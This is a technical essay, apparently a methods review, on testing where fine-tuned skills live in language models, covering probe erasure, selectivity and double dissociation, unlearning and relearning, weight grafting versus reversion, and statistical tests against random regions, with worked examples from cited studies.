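A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict some quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. To test whether a model needs the quantity, researchers commonly delete that direction while the model runs and check whether it gets worse at its task.

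*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction doesn't remove the quantity it reads. Imagine a layer with two activations that both equal *y*, and a probe that reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction turns (*y*, *y*) into (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second activation without loss. If later layers use the first activation, the model breaks even though *y* is still there, but if they use the second, the model is unharmed even if it could not do the task without *y*. We therefore can't tell from either outcome whether the model needs *y*.

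Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a model has to keep track of something as it reads:

- Parity, where the model says at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutations, where it follows the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, with six possible answers.
- Bracket depth, where it says how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

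Jiang trained five kinds of small network on each task, with four training runs each. These were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. All had four layers and 128 activations per token. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768 activations per token.

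The procedure was as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to one layer's activations and delete its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and delete its direction too. Continue until no probe beats chance, or until 100 directions are gone (256 in the pretrained models).
3. Delete all of those directions at once while the model does its task, and record the drop in accuracy as a share of its accuracy above chance.
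4. Do the same with a random subspace of equal dimension, since deleting many directions of any kind can harm a network.

After the first deletion, a new probe was within two points of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 small networks. Deleting the whole subspace had a very different effect. The table gives selected results, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Model | Directions deleted | Drop, probe subspace | Drop, random subspace |
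|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 of 128 | 95% | 0% |
| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations | Small transformer | 96 of 128 | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | Small transformer | 32 of 128 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | Small LSTM | 32 of 128 | 57% | 28% |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 89% | 1% |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 92% | 42% |

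Jiang reports that, on parity and permutations, deleting a single direction lowered the small networks' performance by 0% to 4.9%, whereas deleting the subspace lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks in a separate comparison, so the contrast may be less stark. In Mamba-130M, deleting one direction lowered performance on parity by 0.02%. That result alone would have suggested that the model didn't use a quantity it depends on heavily.

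The random subspaces matter most for bracket depth. When Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions, random deletion alone caused a loss of 31% to 64%, so the table compares the small networks at 32 directions instead. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia-160M on parity and 40 for the small Mamba.

The erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and small network, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe still predicted the answer correctly 86% of the time.

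The location of the erasure is also a reason to expect large drops on parity and permutations. In most of those networks, Jiang erased the subspace after the last of the four layers, where only a normalization step and the output layer remain. The probe predicts the same answer the model has to give, so if a linear probe can no longer recover it there, an output layer that works in much the same way will do poorly too. The bracket results are more informative because most of them come from earlier layers, which are followed by more computation.

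By contrast, in one run a small Mamba trained on parity still did the task perfectly well after 23 deletions had reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. Even after everything linear probes can read is erased, the quantity may survive in some nonlinear form.

Like zeroing, subspace erasure deletes a quantity whether or not the base model already represented it, which is a drawback when studying a fine-tuned skill. Erasure can test whether the model relies on the quantity, but testing whether the model relies on what fine-tuning changed requires reversion.

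### Selectivity

If removing a region wrecks the whole model, N will be high for every skill the model has. Selectivity measures how much of the damage is particular to the target:

selectivity = damage to the target skill − largest damage to any other ability

For the target and any other skill the model gained in the same fine-tuning, the damage is that skill's N. For an ability the base model already had, we can use the share of its above-chance score that is lost, as Kim and colleagues do. Selectivity is 1 if removal erases the target's entire gain and damages nothing else, and 0 or less if it damages something else at least as much as the target.

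Using the largest damage instead of the average keeps many intact abilities from hiding a ruined one, but it also makes the measure sensitive to noise. If 20 other abilities are unharmed and we measure the damage to each with a standard error of two points, then on average the worst of them will appear to have lost nearly four points. Testing the worst-hit ability again on new questions corrects for this.

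### The harder task may break first

If reverting a region removes most of a model's ability to add but very little of its ability to convert dates, the region may be specific to addition, or addition may be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would have harmed it most.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer the organization of the brain from injuries. A patient who has lost one ability and kept another might just have lost the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore put more weight on a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and the reverse is true of another patient. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in the 1950s. If A were just harder than B, an injury that spared A should have spared B too.

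In an example with two skills and two regions, suppose fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20% to 90% on addition and from 40% to 90% on date conversion.

| What we revert | Addition score | Date score | N, addition | N, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Region A | 34 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Region B, if addition is just fragile | 55 | 85 | 50% | 10% |
| Region B, if it is specific to dates | 83 | 55 | 10% | 70% |

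Reverting region A has a selectivity of 60 points for addition. In the third row, reverting a different region also hurts addition far more than dates, so we have no reason to think that A is special. In the fourth row, reverting region B has a selectivity of 60 points for dates, so the fragility of addition can't explain both results.

Fine-tuned skills may be especially fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured how a model's abilities changed when it was fine-tuned further to learn new facts. The abilities that had improved most in post-training, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding, also fell most afterward, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Abilities that had barely improved in post-training hardly changed. Further training is not the same as removing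 a region, but if other disturbances have a similar effect, removing almost any part of the model would appear to selectively damage what it learned last.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two skills rely on separate parts. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 by Plaut and Shallice, who found that graded damage to a small network could produce double dissociations although the network had no separate modules. This can happen when two skills share every parameter but in different proportions. For example, ten parameters might contribute 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 to addition, and 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to date conversion. Removing the first five takes away 73% of the contributions to addition and 27% of those to date conversion. Removing the last five does the reverse. The result is a double dissociation with a selectivity of 45 points each way, although no boundary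 separates the two skills.

The two removals should also take place in the same network. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) opens with two different models retelling Cinderella. One loses some attention heads, and its retelling becomes fragmented, as in Broca's aphasia. The other has its activations changed, and its retelling becomes fluent but irrelevant, as in Wernicke's. Because the models are different, these examples don't show whether either one keeps the two functions separate. Neuropsychologists have to compare different brains, but researchers can make each removal in a separate copy of the same network.

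It also helps to compare removals that do equal harm overall. Roll and colleagues scored their damaged models for 21 symptoms of aphasia, such as repetition and unclear meaning. Symptoms appeared in 57% of responses after damage to attention and 59% after damage to the feed-forward networks, but feed-forward damage led to more vague, repetitive and off-topic text. This difference in the mix of symptoms was small, though it remained when they matched the two kinds of damage by the total number of symptoms.

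The same idea can serve as a control for fine-tuned skills. We can revert random regions, enlarging them until they harm the target skill as much as reverting the proposed region does, and then measure how much they harm other skills. If the model still converts dates just as well after those reversions, the proposed region's selectivity came from addition being easy to damage.

### What else to test

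Selectivity depends on which other abilities we test, and it is easy to get a high value by testing only abilities unlike the removed skill. For example, we would expect removing addition to leave a model's French intact.

Removing a skill is most likely to damage abilities close to it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) removed knowledge of biology from six small language models that they had trained on Wikipedia. They used removal methods designed to preserve performance on unrelated articles. Performance suffered more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, both because these were closer to biology and because the methods were not designed to protect them. A test battery therefore needs to include abilities close to the target that were not used to choose the region or carry out the removal.

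The damage that removal does elsewhere also depends on the model. Wybitul and colleagues had trained the six models to separate biology from other subjects to varying degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the three removal methods did about a quarter as much damage elsewhere in the models with the most separation as in the ordinary model. With the third method, the ordinary model had only about 1.3 times as much damage as those models.

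For a fine-tuned addition skill, a fair battery would include:

- Abilities that addition relies on, such as recognizing digits and writing out a number. If these fail, addition fails too, whatever has happened to the skill itself.
- Close relatives, such as subtraction and counting.
- Other skills from the same fine-tuning run, which are likely to be about as fragile as the target.
- At least one skill that is harder for the model than addition, so that difficulty works against the claim.
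- Writing at some length, since a model can still choose between four options when its prose has fallen apart.

The name of a benchmark is a poor guide to what it tests. When Kim and colleagues zeroed the weights for each of ten abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, they found that GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, depended most on recalling facts and understanding how things are related, while removing quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. On some benchmarks, removing an ability even improved the score. A full grid like theirs, with ten removals and ten benchmarks, reveals such cases and also lets researchers look for double dissociations between any two abilities.

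### Does the skill come straight back?

A model can stop showing a skill while keeping most of what it needs to perform it. Briefly retraining the model after the removal can test for this. If it regains the skill much sooner than a model that never had the skill would learn it, the removal probably suppressed the skill rather than deleting it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text. When both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as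 the model it imitated. All three models had produced nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the faster learning must have come from what was left in the formerly bilingual model's weights. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract.

Studies of unlearning (the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model) often lack a comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the relevant data, because retraining a large model takes so much compute. For a fine-tuned skill, the comparison takes much less compute because the base model, which never had the skill gain, can be used instead. If the base model needs 1,000 steps to learn addition and the reverted model needs 50, then something outside the region still supports addition. Some of that head start may come from other skills in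 the same fine-tuning, though, since learning subtraction would make addition easier to learn. A better comparison is the base model fine-tuned on everything except addition.

Most removals tested this way turn out to be shallow. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen text, to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. After 100 successive removals, accuracy on that text had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1%, but training on the removed text brought accuracy back to 80.0%. The removal was also not selective, because accuracy on text the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. That accuracy later recovered to 65.0%.

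Some of that recovery could be new learning, because the model saw the removed text again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) avoids this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others. After unlearning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got none of the removed facts right. Retraining on 10% of them raised accuracy on the rest to over 60% in the most extreme case.

Skills can also return after training on data that contains none of the removed material, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls benign relearning. This recovery also needs to be compared with that of a model retrained without the removed material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of networks of facts, found that even a retrained model recovers some of the removed facts after this kind of training, presumably because it can infer them from related ones.

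The choice of retraining data can reverse the conclusion about whether a skill was removed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited, but fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain did not bring it back at all.

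A model's failure to relearn what was removed doesn't show that the removal was selective, either. When Xu and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell to zero on both the removed text and the text they wanted to keep, and retraining raised it to only about 2% on each. A relearning test therefore means little without a measure of what else the model lost.

Some evidence suggests that removal lasts longer when it targets the weights that store the knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained facts about invented people into language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let the facts about that group change only those weights, so they knew where the facts were. Existing unlearning methods made the models stop giving the facts, but they mostly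 altered the wrong weights, and attacks brought the facts back. A simple method directed at the correct weights removed the facts and resisted those attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restrict which weights change in this way, so these experiments don't show that it confines facts to such small sets of weights.

However, locating knowledge in a model may not show how best to remove it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which the location of the added knowledge could be identified accurately but did not predict which intervention would work better.

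Fine-tuned skills may also be easier to remove than skills learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger (2024) suggest in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that tests on information from a separate fine-tuning phase can make removal look more robust than tests on information from pretraining. If so, a method that permanently removes a fine-tuned skill may still fail on one learned in pretraining.

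## Reading removal and grafting together

A region can pass the grafting test and fail the removal test, or the other way round. In the toy model, *p* gives the base model the whole of addition when grafted (S = 1), yet the fine-tuned model loses nothing when *p* is set back (N = 0). To interpret either number we need the other, which means scoring four models on the same questions:

| | Complement at base values | Complement at fine-tuned values |
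|---|---|---|
| **Region at base values** | Base model | Reversion |
| **Region at fine-tuned values** | Graft | Fine-tuned model |

Reverting the region is the same operation as grafting the complement, since both leave the base model with only the fine-tuning changes outside the region. The complement alone therefore recovers 1 − N of the gain. When Liao and colleagues reverted the feed-forward parameters of their chart model, for example, N was 2%, so the other changes recover 98% of the gain by themselves. Only grafting the feed-forward changes would show whether they could also recover that much alone.

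### The interaction between region and complement

The left column of the table gives the effect of the region when the complement has its base values, P_graft − P_base. The right column gives its effect when the complement has its fine-tuned values, P_ft − P_reverted. The interaction is the difference between the two:

I = (P_ft − P_reverted) − (P_graft − P_base)

Dividing by the skill gain turns the first bracket into N and the second into S:

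I / (P_ft − P_base) = N − S

We can also write the whole gain as a sum of three parts:

1 = S + (1 − N) + (N − S)

These are what the region achieves alone, what the complement achieves alone, and the interaction. If N − S is zero, the two contributions add up. If it is positive, the region and complement together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. If it is negative, they overlap, and each can supply some of what the other supplies.

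The interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than any of them. If the scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of one point, the interaction has a standard error of two points. That is 5% of a 40-point skill gain, but 50% of a 4-point gain.

### Four cases

Suppose the base model scores 50 and the fine-tuned model 90.

| Case | Graft | Reversion | S | N | N − S | Complement alone |
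|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 86 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Redundant | 86 | 84 | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.75 | 0.85 |
| Joint | 54 | 56 | 0.10 | 0.85 | +0.75 | 0.15 |
| Spread out | 60 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Only the concentrated case supports the words "located in", and even then the region has to be small and its removal selective.

In the redundant case, either the region or the rest of the update is enough to give the base model the skill, so it is fair to say that the region contains a copy of the skill. A developer could graft the region onto the base model, but reverting it would barely weaken the skill, and monitoring only the region could miss the skill. This kind of redundancy may be common for factual knowledge. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the layers that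 Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to get from a name to a fact about it, and found several interchangeable routes to the same fact.

In the joint case, the fine-tuned model depends on the region, so reverting the region can disable the skill. But the complement's lost gain is 1 − S, or 0.90, slightly higher than the region's. Removal experiments alone would therefore give equally good grounds for locating the skill in the complement.

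The interpretation of the spread-out case depends on the size of the region. If the region is a quarter of the update, a quarter of the gain is its proportional share. If it is only a ten-thousandth of the update, it matters far more than an average region of that size, though three quarters of the skill still lies outside it.

### What the averages can hide

S and N are averages over questions, and a model may rely on the region for some questions and not for others. Take only the questions that fine-tuning turned from wrong to right, and assume the hybrids do no better or worse than their parents on the rest. Each of these questions then falls into one of four groups: the model gets it right with the region alone (share *a*), with the complement alone (*c*), with either one (*r*), or only with both (*j*). It follows that

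S = *a* + *r*, N = *a* + *j*, and N − S = *j* − *r*.

So an interaction of zero can mean that the contributions add up, or that redundant and joint questions cancel out. If S and N are both 0.5, the region might be solely responsible for half of the questions, or for none of them, with half redundant and half joint. Higher values reduce this ambiguity. If both are 0.90, *a* must be at least 0.80. Sorting the questions into the four groups takes no extra experiments, because scoring the four models already produced the answers.

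The choice of metric can also create an interaction. In the toy model, addition works if *p* + *q* exceeds ½, which makes *p* and *q* redundant. If the threshold were 1½, addition would require both parameters, which would make them joint. In both versions, if we score the sum *p* + *q* instead of the answer, each parameter contributes half and the interaction is zero.

Real models may work in a similar way. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that when a language model recalls a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in, it adds up contributions from four independent mechanisms, and that a single contribution may be too weak to produce the answer. If we measured only accuracy, these mechanisms would seem to depend on each other, even though the model just adds their contributions. This is a reason to compute the interaction on a continuous score, such as the margin, before concluding that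 two regions depend on each other.

### Dynamic weight grafting

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (later retitled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*), tested both sufficiency and necessity to find out when a model retrieves a fact it learned in fine-tuning. The model might add the information to the residual stream while reading a name ("enrichment"), or look it up at the last token, just before answering ("recall").

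An ordinary graft uses one set of weights for the whole prompt, so it can't separate these possibilities. Nief and colleagues instead let the weights change from one token to the next:

1. For each token in the prompt, choose which components (whole layers, or single weight matrices) will use fine-tuned weights there.
2. Put in those weights and process the token.
3. Store the vectors that attention heads at later tokens will read from this one.
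4. Restore the base weights and go on to the next token.

The mask γ now has an entry for each component at each token position, and the four-model comparison works as before. Nief and colleagues preferred this method to activation patching because replacing an activation also overwrites information from earlier in the computation.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT2-XL. The training text came from 1,000 invented records of films and their casts, each written in five article-style and five shorter templates, many of them questions and answers. One dataset paired real actors with invented films, another used invented actors and films, and a third paired real films with reshuffled casts, so that the new facts contradicted facts the models might already have learned.

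The main test prompt had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". A model passed if the start of the right co-star's name was among its five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient measure because the prompt has other reasonable continuations, such as "the". The "first entity" is the actor named in the prompt, and the results are for made-up films with real actors.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
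|---|---|
| None (base model) | Near zero |
| All (fine-tuned model) | 100% in Gemma |
| First entity only | 28% in GPT2-XL, which seems to have the strongest enrichment pathway |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama |
| First entity and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, in all four models |
| Everything except those two | Near zero in all four models |
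| Everything except the first entity | Higher than the last token alone in every model but Gemma, by a wide margin in Pythia and GPT2-XL |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT2-XL, which did much better |

Together, the two positions are a concentrated region, with S and N both close to 1. Results were similar on the other two datasets and for a question-form prompt ending in "An actor named". The result for that prompt helps rule out the possibility that the last token matters only because it is the preposition in "starred with".

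The individual positions are harder to classify. For the last token in Gemma, S is about 0.53 and N is close to 1, so N − S is about 0.47. Gemma can answer roughly half of the questions with fine-tuned weights at the last token alone, but the other half also require them somewhere else. Fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token achieve almost nothing. So for about half of the facts, fine-tuned weights are necessary at the last token but not at the first entity.

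### How a pair can be necessary when neither member is

GPT2-XL comes closest to having two pathways that can substitute for each other. It keeps some of the new facts with base weights at only the last token or only the first entity, but almost none with base weights at both.

These results are consistent. When we revert only one member of a pair, the other keeps its fine-tuned values and can support the skill, but when we revert both, nothing is left to compensate. As with *p* and *q* in the toy model, testing the members one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The same can happen with any number of parts. If a skill has five interchangeable copies, removing any four or fewer will leave it intact.

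Such results support the claim that the model needs *at least one* of the two pathways, as Nief and colleagues put it. For many of the facts, it would be wrong to say that both are necessary.

Results from GPT2-XL and Pythia also suggest that there are more than two pathways. In both models, using fine-tuned weights at every position except the first entity worked much better than using them at the last token alone, so the tokens in between must contribute something. Nief and colleagues suggest that these tokens can carry information about the film from the actor's name to the last token, but they did not investigate this further. When the prompt included the film's title, the title was another source of information. It was not enough on its own to retrieve the co-star, but using fine-tuned weights at the title and last token worked better in every model than using them at the last token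 alone.

The accuracy of a single pathway also depends on the training. With a tenth of the learning rate and with ordinary web text and film reviews mixed in, the overall pattern was similar, but either pathway alone was less accurate. So we shouldn't treat the 53% and 28% as fixed properties of Gemma and GPT2-XL.

### Which components do the recalling?

A graft of all the weights at the last token includes everything the model learned about the format of the task as well as the facts. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse", in which a model trained only on sentences of the form "A starred with B" usually fails when asked who starred with B. They trained a *task model* on one direction and a *relation model* on both, then tested the direction that only the relation model had seen. Both models had learned the format of the task, but only the relation model had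 learned the facts in that direction.

They then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, it was nearly enough to move the feed-forward networks and the output projection, which is the matrix that writes the attention heads' results back into the residual stream. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output projection lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Moving the rest of the attention mechanism made little difference.

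But when the receiving model was the base model, which had not been trained on the task, the same components worked only with help from the task model's attention weights, both at the last token and at the actor's name. The recall components are therefore close to sufficient in a model that can already do the task, but need other changes as well in one that can't. S always depends on the receiving model, and a claim about the whole skill gain requires using the base model as the receiver.

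These experiments all used text built from templates. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after Gemma, with five rewordings of each article. Grafting the first entity and last token together again came close to the fine-tuned accuracy, and grafting everything except them did no better than the base model. Each pathway alone was weaker than on the templates, so Nief and colleagues also measured how often the answer was among the 50 most likely tokens. This test is also less controlled, because the order of names in the articles varies and some facts about the films may have been in Gemma's original training data.

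### Are the hybrids just broken?

A graft or a reversion may fail because its base and fine-tuned parts don't fit together, not because it lacks the skill.

The film experiments provide some evidence of this. Nief and colleagues found that their hybrids sometimes put most of their probability on common words and punctuation. In one case, Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name gave "a" a probability of 37%, "an" 15% and "the" 9%, while the correct name, Robert, came fourth with 1.6%. This counted as correct because Robert was in the top five, but a stricter measure would have counted it as wrong. Nief and colleagues suspect that the mixture of features makes the model uncertain, so it defaults to words that are frequent in any text.

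However, the hybrid with fine-tuned weights at the first entity and last token also switches weights partway through the prompt, and it works nearly as well as the fine-tuned model. Switching therefore does not in itself break these networks. The failures also look more like missing knowledge than a broken network. When GPT2-XL had fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two positions, its most likely continuations included John, Jason, Chris and Tom, which fit the sentence but show no knowledge of the film.

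I think this answers the objection for the main result, but not for every result of this type. A hybrid that succeeds must contain what the skill needs, however unnatural the hybrid is. A hybrid that fails may lack something the skill needs, or mixing may have damaged it. Damage lowers the scores of both the graft and the reversion, which lowers S and raises N. If mixing costs each hybrid 10 points in the spread-out case above, the graft's score drops from 60 to 50 and the reversion's from 80 to 70. S then falls from 0.25 to 0 and N rises from 0.25 to 0.50, so a region that only contributed its share now appears to be joint with its complement.

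The objection therefore casts the most doubt on a verdict of "joint" and the least on a verdict of "redundant", since redundancy requires both hybrids to do well. One way to check for damage is to score the hybrids on something the base and fine-tuned models do equally well, such as predicting ordinary text. If the hybrids do worse than either original model, some of their loss on the target skill probably has the same cause.

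### Why a region has to be small

A region that covers the whole update gets perfect scores (S = 1, N = 1 and no interaction) for any skill and any model. A small region that passes both tests will also still pass after we add a million parameters that have nothing to do with the skill.

A claim therefore needs to state the region's size. A region can look misleadingly small as a share of the model's parameters when fine-tuning changed few of them. If fine-tuning changed 2% of the parameters and the region covers 1%, the region is half of the update. The region's share of the changed parameters and its share of the total movement are better measures. Regions defined by token position need to be measured differently. In "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the first entity and last token cover three of the seven words, and the region includes every parameter at those positions. That result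 shows when the model retrieves the information, but it doesn't identify a small set of weights. The component experiments then looked for such a set.

A small region can still contain passengers, so we also want the region to be minimal, with no part we could drop without loss. To check this, we drop one part at a time and test the remaining parts again after each successful removal. Retesting is necessary because, in a region that contains both *p* and *q* from the toy model, each looks superfluous as long as the graft still includes the other.

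Minimality also depends on which test the region has to pass:

| Addition works if | Smallest region with S = 1 | Smallest region with N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* exceeds ½ | *p* | *p* |
| *p* + *q* exceeds ½ | *p* or *q* | *p* and *q* together |
| *p* + *q* exceeds 1½ | *p* and *q* together | *p* or *q* |

Searching for the smallest graft that works tends to find one copy of a skill that is stored redundantly, while searching for the smallest removal that does damage tends to find one part of a skill that depends on several parts together. The two searches find the same region when the skill is concentrated, so running both and comparing the results is a useful check on whether it is.

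### Comparing a region with random ones

An S of 0.6 for a region of 10,000 parameters is impressive if other regions of its size average 0.05, but not if they average 0.55. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a set of statistical tests for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks that supposedly carry out a task. To run a circuit by itself, they kept its connections and fed every other connection with activations from an altered prompt, for example one in which a war began in 1901 instead of 1973. To knock the circuit out, they fed the altered activations to the circuit's connections and kept the rest.

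Their test of sufficiency works like this:

1. Measure how closely the circuit's scores match the full model's.
2. Build 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each reaches a set size.
3. Count how many of them match the model less closely than the proposed circuit does.
4. Reject the null hypothesis, that the proposed circuit beats no more than 90% of random ones, if a count this high would occur less than 5% of the time under it.

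With 100 random circuits, the proposed one has to beat at least 96. A test of "partial necessity" makes the same kind of comparison with knockouts, checking whether removing the proposed circuit does more harm than removing random ones.

Shi and colleagues applied these and three stricter tests to six known circuits. Two were synthetic, built into small transformers by hand, so the right answer was known. The others complete a repeated sequence (induction), pick the right name in a sentence about two people (indirect object), choose a year later than a given one (greater-than), and fill in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function (docstring). The stricter tests were:

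- *Equivalence*: on a random question, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other.
- *Independence*: after the knockout, how well the model does on a question is unrelated to how well the intact model does on it.
- *Minimality*: no connection in the circuit is superfluous.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
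| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The four discovered circuits were still far from random. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect.

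We can't measure how little a superfluous connection matters without knowing which connections are superfluous. For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. They repeat this thousands of times to estimate the apparent effect of removing a useless connection. A connection in the original circuit is suspect if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect.

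Much of this also applies to fine-tuned skills. We can draw 100 random regions from the parameters that fine-tuning changed, each matched to the proposed region in size and total movement, and compute S and N for each. To test minimality, we can add other changed parameters to the proposed region at random, then compare the effect of dropping them with the effect of dropping the original ones. If the region has thousands of parameters, we can drop them in groups.

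The independence test does not carry over well, because even a perfect reversion only restores the base model, which will tend to struggle with the same hard questions as the fine-tuned one. A better standard is whether the reverted model does about as well as the base model, and N measures this.

The result also depends on where we draw the random regions from. When Shi and colleagues drew random circuits only from connections outside the proposed circuit, knocking out the proposed circuit did more harm than knocking out random ones for all four discovered circuits. When they drew from the whole model, the docstring circuit no longer passed, since random draws could include some of its own connections. Drawing only from outside the circuit makes the test easier to pass, so a paper should state which method it used.

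Removal scores alone can also mislead here. For greater-than and indirect objects, knocking out the *entire model* did less harm than knocking out the circuit when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. The equivalent for a fine-tuned skill is an N above 1. When a region passes a removal test by that much, the score probably reflects damage from mixing as well as the loss of the skill.

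A region found by fitting a mask can easily beat random regions, so it also needs the control proposed earlier, a mask fitted to an update that lacks the skill. Even a trivial advantage over random regions becomes statistically significant with enough draws. If a region has an S of 0.90 and random regions of equal movement range from 0.85 to 0.89, it beats all of them, but almost any other region would have served nearly as well.

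## Stability: does repeated training yield the same region?

S and N are both measured on a single fine-tuned model. A region can score well on both and still be specific to one training run, in which case anyone who trains the model again will have to look for the skill again. To check for this, we can repeat the training from the same base model, find the region each time, and measure how much the regions overlap.

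### What can differ between two runs

Every run starts from the same base parameters, but several other things can change:

- *The seed*, which sets the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model happens to sample. (We can also change the data order alone and keep the other random choices fixed.)
- *The training set*, when we draw new examples of the same task.
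- *The algorithm or the optimizer*. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, switching from SGD to AdamW decided whether a small region existed at all.
- *The procedure that selects the region*. A fitted mask depends on the labeled examples and the starting mask, and a mask of "changed" parameters depends on how large a change has to be to count.

The selection procedure can return different regions even when two training runs produce identical models. In the toy model where either *p* or *q* is enough for addition, suppose both runs end with *p* = *q* = 1. A search for the smallest graft that works might return *p* for the first run and *q* for the second, and these regions don't overlap.

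### Measuring overlap

Let A and B be the regions from two runs. The one-sided overlap is the share of one region that also lies in the other:

o_A = |A ∩ B| / |A| and o_B = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, treats the two regions alike:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For regions of equal size, a one-sided overlap o corresponds to a Jaccard index of J = o / (2 − o), so an overlap of 60% is the same result as a J of 43%. Papers use both measures, so we can't compare their figures without converting them.

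Two regions drawn at random also overlap. Suppose A contains a share *a* of the model's *n* parameters and B contains a share *b*. Each parameter is in both with probability *ab*, so the expected intersection has *abn* parameters. Dividing by the size of A, *an*, gives an expected o_A of *b*. Likewise, the expected o_B is *a*, and J is about *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*).

This baseline depends heavily on the size of the regions. If each region covers half the parameters, we would expect a 50% overlap by chance. If the regions are as small as Panigrahi and colleagues' (0.01% of the parameters), we would expect less than one shared parameter. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their fitted regions with masks of the parameters that had the most Fisher information in the *base* model. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. J was between 8% and 11%,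 which they describe as minimal, but this is at least 1,500 times the 0.005% we would expect from random regions. The Fisher calculation had therefore found part of the region without using the fine-tuned model.

To compare regions of different sizes, we can ask how far the overlap has moved from chance, *c*, toward its maximum:

excess = (o − c) / (o_max − c)

The maximum overlap is 1 as a fraction of the smaller region. As a fraction of the larger region, it is the smaller size divided by the larger, because the smaller region can't cover all of the larger one.

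### The sparse updates of reinforcement learning

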